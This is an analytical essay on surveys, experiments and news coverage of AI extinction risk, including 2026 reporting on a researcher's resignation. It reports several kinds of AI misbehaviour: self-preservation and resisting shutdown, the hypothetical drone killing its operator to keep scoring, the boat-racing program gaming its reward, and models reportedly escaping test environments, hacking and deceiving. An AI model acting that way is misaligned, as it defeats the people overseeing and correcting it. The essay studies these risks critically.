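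Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The 21% are those who said they knew the term at least fairly well. Another 16% said they knew it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share is higher if any of the remaining 63% ticked "heard of it", but Field doesn't say how many did.

The respondents didn't know all of the machine-learning terms either. For example, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard the name. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most people in machine learning do roughly this in their work, so evidently researchers can use an idea daily without being familiar with its textbook name.

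Instrumental convergence may be a similar case. Although 63% of respondents barely knew the term, if at all, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI systems. This is close to the conclusion of instrumental convergence, but it leaves out the reason, which is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The word "spontaneously" also fits films in which a machine wakes up and decides it wants to live, and the survey can't distinguish respondents who had worked out the reasoning themselves from those who remembered such a film. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and the survey did not include an invented term to catch overclaiming.

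The full results show the share of respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading, and the average rating in each professional group. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
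| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
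| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers about how near AGI is have probably dated, since AI has advanced a great deal since early 2025.

The survey's headline result is the 77% in the last row, who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Like agreeing with the 2023 extinction statement, this commits people to very little. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of the sample agreed with both this and the claim that such risks are generally overstated. The two opinions are compatible, because a danger can be both real and exaggerated. Respondents also had different dangers in mind. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that the pressing problem was "evil corporations using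 AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow harms such as fake news and growing inequality. Both could agree that researchers should be concerned without having thought about AI escaping human control.

The result on self-preservation is more surprising. Safety researchers were more familiar with AI safety terms than the other groups, but they averaged only about a third of a point higher on the statement closest to instrumental convergence. They differed from the other groups by about one and a half points on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. This suggests that the groups disagree less about whether a system would want to stay on than about the fourth step of the argument, whether it could stop people from switching it off.

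### Tools, agents and a weak correlation

Field found that answers tended to group into two "distinct world views". In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work, and they wanted AGI sooner. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers ought to be concerned. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI.

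These tendencies don't sort respondents neatly into two camps. On average, both academics and industry researchers leaned slightly towards thinking that the risks are overstated and slightly towards expecting AI to have self-preservation drives, two positions that belong to opposite world views.

Field bases the claim about ignorance on how these beliefs relate to familiarity with the safety terms. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The square of that correlation is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief. Field calls the relationship strong in the conclusion, but it would have been too weak to appear in the survey's diagram of linked beliefs, which leaves out correlations weaker than 0.25.

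The seven safety researchers could account for much of the negative correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and scepticism about the risks. They averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, as expected in their job, a rough calculation suggests they could produce a correlation of between −0.15 and −0.2 on their own, even if familiarity and scepticism were unrelated among everyone else. Most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship, so a good part of the result may reflect who Field happened to know.

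In a comparison that holds up better, 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the 15% to between 20% and 25%, which is still well below 41%. But only three or four people in the group familiar with the term agreed.

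### Whether ignorance makes people sceptical

Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the worry is silly. In almost any field, people who know the vocabulary are more likely to accept the claims. A survey would probably find this for astrology as well as epidemiology, even though only the epidemiologists are largely right.

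Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning terms. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know how it works, with about as much evidence as Field has for the opposite claim.

A better test is to give people information and see whether they change their minds, which the four readings did on a small scale. The first was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, the second was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about dangerous technologies in general, and the third was a dramatic near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's text should have made readers less sceptical.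 Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

Field attributes this to robust world views. The readings were also short, taking less than five minutes, and only about 22 people per text reached the last part of the survey. People also tend to repeat a rating they have just given. So the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and it is weak evidence of what a book or a month of study would do.

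Some respondents rejected the readings for reasons unrelated to whether they knew the terms. One complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, noting that if transistors kept shrinking at their historical rate, they would eventually be smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. This is an objection to the first step of the argument, that companies will succeed in building such systems, and someone can make it well without having heard of instrumental convergence.

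Gates's interviews are more informative because the researchers heard the arguments before judging them. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates explained that highly intelligent systems might fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they might have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Of the 95 who responded to the point about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, but could apparently follow the argument after a few minutes of explanation.

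Gates found in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to be sympathetic. Sympathy was also more common among researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with more widely cited work, which does not suggest that worried people are weaker at AI research. Gates made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

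Five or six months later, 82 of the researchers answered follow-up questions, and 42 of them said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. An hour of conversation may therefore do more than a five-minute text. But Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed, and people who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it. In an online comment, Gates added that few people had replied to the invitations, which biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may be inclined to tell an interviewer that the interview mattered.

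### Larger and later surveys

Nobody seems to have published a larger survey in 2025 or 2026 that measures both AI researchers' familiarity with safety concepts and their concern. The nearest substitute is AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It measured how much thought respondents had given to the subject, which is closer to understanding than recognising a term, though someone can think about a question for years without understanding it.

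Respondents who had thought a lot about the risk of extinction or permanent loss of human power gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%, but those who had thought more gave extremely good outcomes a higher median, 15% compared with 10%. People who have thought more about AI may expect it to have larger effects, both good and bad.

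The survey also asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many AI researchers therefore suspect that worried people don't know the AI research, whereas Field suspects that sceptics don't know the safety research.

Surveys may also miss the best-informed sceptics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that their framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If other knowledgeable sceptics decline for the same reason, those who respond will seem less informed than sceptics are overall.

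In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks in their own areas, then chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first among the concerns, with 26.8%, and also ranked high for severity. Over-reliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity. Perhaps experts, like everyone else, worry more about the most visible risks when they consider areas outside their own.

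Specialists who know a subject well can still disagree about it, as forecasters did after studying each other's arguments for weeks. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. They recruited seven through published work on the topic, and sought out critics as well as supporters. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than researchers at leading AI companies that it would cause explosive growth. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, but they also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress, so the difference could come from better information or wishful thinking.

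## What a headline or a single paragraph does to readers

The texts that Field gave to AI researchers took up to five minutes to read. Much of what the public sees about AI risk is shorter, often just a headline or a shared paragraph. Several teams have tested how such texts affect the public, usually by asking people how worried they are or how likely they think a disaster is.

### Ten arguments and a text about music

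*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out each argument in a few short steps, followed by counterarguments. Grace and Young then tested the arguments on the American public, partly to see whether the ones they thought weakest would also fail to persuade other people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round.

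Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", which is roughly their p(doom). Each then read one of eleven texts, answered whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts were the arguments. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction presenting it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

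The table groups the texts by how well they raised people's estimates in the main round, where participants did not see the counterarguments.

| Text | Main claim | A counterargument from the list | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | With much more power, people who agree today might choose futures that others find catastrophic | Human values may be fairly similar | Top three |
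| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them | Inventing a weapon doesn't make its use likely | Top three |
| Loss of control via speed | Events may move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may speed up human decisions too | Top three |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, so superior AI will dominate humans | Elephants are cleverer than beetles but don't dominate them | Middle three |
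| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable systems with goals that conflict with human welfare | AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for people | Middle three |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI and so lose control of the future | Superior software has not disempowered its users so far | Middle three |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | The harm need not be large enough to threaten humanity | Bottom five |
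| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off | AI's effect on competition is unclear | Bottom five |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts too | Bottom five |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute substantially to making music | None | Third from bottom |
| Expert opinion | Typical experts often put the risk at somewhere between 0.4% and 5% | Nobody has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead | Bottom |

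The argument about competent non-aligned agents, which is the closest to the five-step case for losing control, ranked in the middle. The top three arguments were about people misusing AI's power or failing to keep up with events. That fits Quinnipiac's later finding that more Americans fear humans using AI to do harm than fear autonomous AI.

In the first round, participants saw counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. The main round left out the counterarguments, and 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. Across the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. One reader in fifty going from 5% to 70% would be enough to produce that rise.

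The rise could also be due to chance. In a group of 500, those percentages mean about 100 people went up and 75 went down. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to go either way, a gap that large would occur about one time in fifteen. The split of 21 to 7 is harder to explain by chance, but it comes from a separate, very small round, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

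A reader who commented on the results called it embarrassing for humans that counterarguments could reverse the effect, but the reversal may have been reasonable. Someone who has vaguely heard that AI is dangerous may assume the reasons are stronger than they are, and sensibly lower their estimate after seeing them alongside the objections. Or participants may just have gone along with whatever they read last. The same reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help separate these explanations.

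The music text ranked third of the eleven for how compelling people found it, although it doesn't mention danger. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* charitably suggested that the text is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that people rated it as one. If so, they took "compelling" to mean something like "true and clearly put", and a high rating doesn't show that they thought the text supported the conclusion about AI risk. People who did look for a link between music and the end of humanity should have given it a 1.

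All eleven average ratings also fell between 2 and 3, and each text had only about 45 readers, so the third-ranked text may not differ reliably from the eighth. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A poll showing that people find an argument compelling therefore doesn't show that they followed it or believe its conclusion. Participants' own reports of whether they understood the text aren't enough to show that they did, since Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand even simple devices such as zips.

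The argument from expert opinion did worst, which interested AI Impacts because people often cite experts when they publicly defend worry about extinction. But participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, and according to the comments, the text they read gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Anyone who started well above 5% and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. The result is therefore compatible with people deferring to experts, which would have made many of them less worried.

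People's starting estimates depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or chose a button that covered a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower answers, perhaps because the options "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem acceptable. Those who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. AI Impacts counted each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so the 5–25% button became √(5 × 25), or about 11%. The median of all the starting estimates was also 11%, so it may reflect the popularity of that button more than people's considered judgement.

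AI Impacts calls the exercise "a small and scrappy poll" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. The ranking of the arguments is the weakest part, because if about a third of each text's 45 readers changed their estimates, each argument's rank is based on about 16 people. The question also covered two very different outcomes. One commenter did not know what "substantially disempowered" meant and could think of versions that would not be particularly bad.

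### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran much larger and more careful experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI is already doing, as some critics fear. Between February and June 2024 they recruited 10,800 people for three preregistered studies: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

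In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening passages about existential risks from AI, a second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three sets would be equally well written. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

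In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. The ten-year limit favours this answer, since several of the immediate harms had already happened. Participants also gave existential and immediate harms about the same rating for impact, which is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity. The wording of the statements may have blurred the difference, or people may not have pictured extinction when they rated it.

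The next table shows the average effect of reading the extinction headlines. A plus sign means readers gave higher ratings than the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
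| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look like real effects even if the headlines did nothing, so they adjusted the results. After the adjustment, the only statistically significant results were both increases for existential harm and the first study's increase for immediate harm. The main finding was less certain when people in the third study used a ten-point scale, because the increase of 0.31 was no longer significant after the adjustment.

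The best evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, but the drop was probably chance. People who had read about extinction thought that bias, misinformation and similar harms would matter less. Relative to the length of the scale, the drop was nearly as large as the main effect, and its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just missed the threshold for significance. However, the same people rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, and neither result appeared in the larger third study. A small distracting effect remains possible.

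These studies are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals stop worrying about present harms. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. A participant can give both dangers a 9, but an editor who runs an extinction story on the front page has to move another story further back.

The questions also measured concern rather than understanding. A reader could raise their rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe from 3 to 4 after learning only that serious newspapers print such headlines. The questions would not distinguish that reader from one who had worked out why a system might resist control.

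Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came a little closer to checking what readers took in. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" and "decides", changes people's views, and found little or no effect. For comparison, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. They gave participants a short comprehension test after each article and excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine from the analysis. In the Doomsday group, 97 of 100 people passed.

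Those 97 became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, even though they had just read and apparently remembered a packet about catastrophic risks. The change on testing is less certain than the change on society, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, but asked the same question about society both times.

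### What makes people willing to act

Campaigners need people to sign petitions and write to their representatives, and concern alone may not get them to do it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to take such actions. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

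Jobs came first, messages about children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. But existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups, so the abstract overstates the results in calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

This method ranks messages well because people can't rate them all highly, but it can't show whether a message works. Even if all six themes made people want to sign a petition, one would still come last. The low score for existential risk is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise concern compared with reading nothing.

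Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could write about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real", lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which was otherwise about average. Respondents were also choosing between sentences in a survey. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

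Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as "a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety". The four take the danger of extinction as established and propose winning support through more familiar worries. A parent alarmed about chatbots might back safety testing before release and independent audits, which could also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This may work politically, but the parent could support both measures without having heard of instrumental convergence.

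Their purpose also affects how they explain the result. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Much of the public, they write, may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely. A well-informed sceptic who had examined all five steps and rejected one would also choose the extinction message as the least compelling.

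Extinction also came last in a British trial, but jobs did not come first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. This group also works for campaigners, and its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promises evidence that they can use immediately. The agreement on extinction makes that part of the American result more credible, but the order of the other themes seems to depend on the country, the wording or the method.

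An account of a real event may persuade people more than general warnings do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to a script about AI risk. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the July groups had dismissed as conjecture seemed plausible to the August groups.

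Engagious gives no figures for the size of this effect and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain all of it. Still, the incident gave participants a better reason to change their minds than a list of famous names would. A model that breaks out of its test environment is evidence about the third and fourth steps of the argument. The strength of that evidence depends on details such as what the model was trying to do and how soon anyone noticed. Many participants instead brought up the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the July groups, participants had supported six specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

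### Texts that move readers and texts that inform them

In an honours project that Tabi Ward led, 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the other half used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, but the ones about a single victim raised more. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only one not based on a real news report.

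For someone deciding how much to worry, statistics are usually more useful than one victim's story, which doesn't show how many others there are. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of real harm because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They write that such stories help to make AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". That is reasonable advice for a campaign, but readers who judge the odds by instinct will get them wrong. An industry advertisement about one patient whose life AI saved would mislead them in the same way.

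The most informative short texts in these studies were probably the AI Impacts arguments with counterarguments. The one on competent non-aligned agents explains in four sentences how building AI systems that pursue goals could lead to losing the future to them, then lists three objections. A reader who remembered it could state the steps and give an objection, answering two of the four questions that test whether someone understands a view. In the small first round, texts in this form lowered people's estimates, so including the objections suits teaching better than campaigning.

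No one asked readers to repeat the argument, so it is unknown whether they remembered any of it. A better experiment would give one group the nerve agent story, another an argument with objections and replies, and a third the text about music. A week later, all participants would explain in their own words why an AI system might resist being switched off and what could be wrong with that explanation. They would then judge an unfamiliar case, such as the scheduling software that copied itself to a second server. The people grading the answers would not know which text each participant had read or how worried that participant was. Readers of the nerve agent story might well be the most worried but score no higher than readers of the text about music.

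## News reports: a drone test that never took place, and the extinction stories of September 2026

Researchers wrote or selected the texts in the experiments on headlines and short arguments, but an ordinary news report passes through several people before it reaches a reader, and each can introduce an error or catch one. In a well-known case from 2023, the error was in the original remark, and reporters repeated it accurately. In September 2026 the exact wording of the original remarks was public, but some retellings still misstated who had said what.

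### The drone that did not kill its operator

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described training an AI-controlled drone in simulation to find and destroy missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. Because the refusals kept it from earning points, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then penalised it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

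The society published this in its highlights of the conference, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. The passage spread on social media, and on 1 June Vice ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". Other outlets followed. A spokesperson then told Insider that the Air Force had run no such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction from Hamilton, who said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

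Vice's headline matched the conference summary and even said that the test was simulated, so comparing the two would not have exposed the mistake. Calling the Air Force before publication probably would have, since it denied the story within about a day. A reporter could also have asked Hamilton which system the test used, who ran it and whether anyone had written it up.

An engineer might have noticed that if the drone needed permission to fire, killing the operator would have ended its supply of points. The story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless the operator refused, and if someone had programmed the operator and the tower into the simulation as possible targets. A careless designer could build such a simulation, so this doesn't prove the story false, but it is a good reason to ask for details. The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, so Hamilton's own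 correction is better evidence, although he worked for the Air Force too.

The story illustrates the second and third steps of the argument about losing control unusually well. The trainers reward points instead of what they want, and the drone, without any hostility, attacks anyone who keeps it from getting points. But a thought experiment shows only that someone can imagine an outcome. Hamilton said in his correction that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. A sceptic can fairly reply that an experiment would be needed to find out whether AI systems behave this way.

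Reporters who wanted a real example could have used one from 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more points than finishing the race. This example supports the second step but not the third, because the program did not resist anyone.

### How one resignation became world news

By early 2026, AI extinction had dropped out of public conversation. A March podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), recalled the warnings of a few years before and observed that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties.

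Events over the summer brought the subject back into the news. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). At the end of July, more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In August, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), mentions both the call and the pause.

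On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

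Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic agreed with Coxon, which made his warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) quotes his reply in full. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

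The press reported the story within hours, and Coxon had a Wikipedia article by the next day, as Gizmodo noted in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. He set off the coverage but presented little new evidence. The evidence came mostly from the summer's incidents, and Hubinger supplied the percentage that many reports repeated.

### Accurate reports and stretched ones

Associated Press and AFP got the central facts right, and both quoted Coxon's main claim correctly. AFP included Hubinger's view that the risk from current models is low and Coxon's view that Anthropic's safety efforts are genuine. Associated Press mentioned that sceptics suspect such warnings are marketing.

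Other, looser retellings include a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, a newspaper column, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), and an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, took the warning as proof of an emergency, while Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, dismissed it as fiction.

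| Where | What it said | What Coxon or his colleagues said |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV | Coxon left Anthropic after a "three-year stint" | He spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
| The Straits Times, headline | "They're playing with our lives" | He wrote "gambling", as the article itself reports further down |
| The Straits Times, AI-generated summary | Anthropic admits it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI | Hubinger wrote this in his own post |
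| The Irish Times, headline | A 10% chance of death by 2030 | Hubinger said more than 10% within the next decade, which runs to 2036 |
| TechSpot | Anthropic has no plan for what to do if AI kills everyone | Hubinger said it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is meant to prevent that |
| Hopkins | Hubinger was Coxon's "boss" | Hubinger leads alignment science, and Coxon worked on pretraining |
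| Newport, headline | Anthropic "threatened to kill billions of people" | Employees said they feared that AI could kill everyone |
| Bode | Coxon's main concern is that software has become sentient | His widely quoted posts are about ability and power and don't mention sentience |

Several of these slips are harmless, but the Irish Times headline changes the claim by combining Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's date. Hubinger gave the 10% for "within the next decade," which means 2036, while Coxon said "by the end of the decade," which means 2030, and gave no percentage. If the 10% were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger would probably not spread it evenly, because he worries mainly about future systems that improve themselves, but he didn't give a figure for 2030.

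Reports also disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Axios he had been there four months (*Scoop*, 2026), while TechSpot dates his move to July 2026. Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) gives about six weeks, or at most a few months. He was new there by any of these accounts, so he had seen much less of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. The word usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He complained that the race would force companies to cut corners later, and that taking part in it was already irresponsible. Other people can assess that judgement without inside knowledge, because it is about a public situation.

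His most quoted sentence, about what the people building AI believe, is accurate for at least some of them. But someone who puts the risk at 2% can say that AI "could" kill everyone, and so can someone who puts it at 60%. The sentence is also about beliefs, so confirming it shows that the fear is sincere but not whether it is justified.

A reader who followed the coverage could have learned parts of four steps of the argument. Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire power and resources, which covers the first step and part of the fifth. Marks wrote that developers can't program AI systems to behave as they want, which is the second. In the Axios interview, Coxon said that models detect when they are being tested and that a company under pressure to race will skip parts of its oversight. Both points belong to the fourth step. The widely quoted passages do not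 explain the third step, which is why a system with a slightly wrong goal would work against the people running it. Without that explanation, the other steps sound like a prediction that machines will become malicious, which may be partly why Bode thought Coxon was talking about sentience.

Databases can pick up the same distortions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that draws on news reports. Its entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (OECD, 2026) logs the resignation itself, with a description written by an AI system. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous would include that resignation in the total.

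### Why this warning spread and earlier ones did not

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg overstates the likeness when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. In the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety at OpenAI had taken "a backseat to shiny products", which is much less alarming than a forecast that everyone might die.

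X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the counts don't show how many people saw the posts. But the Associated Press wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Lichtenberg described the views as 100 million accounts.

One of Lichtenberg's two explanations is that Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Trackers found that opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, so Coxon had an audience that already disliked the industry. This is plausible, but Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got little attention. People may also oppose a data centre over their electricity bills without having any view about extinction. The models' break-outs over the summer, between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, seem at least as likely a cause.

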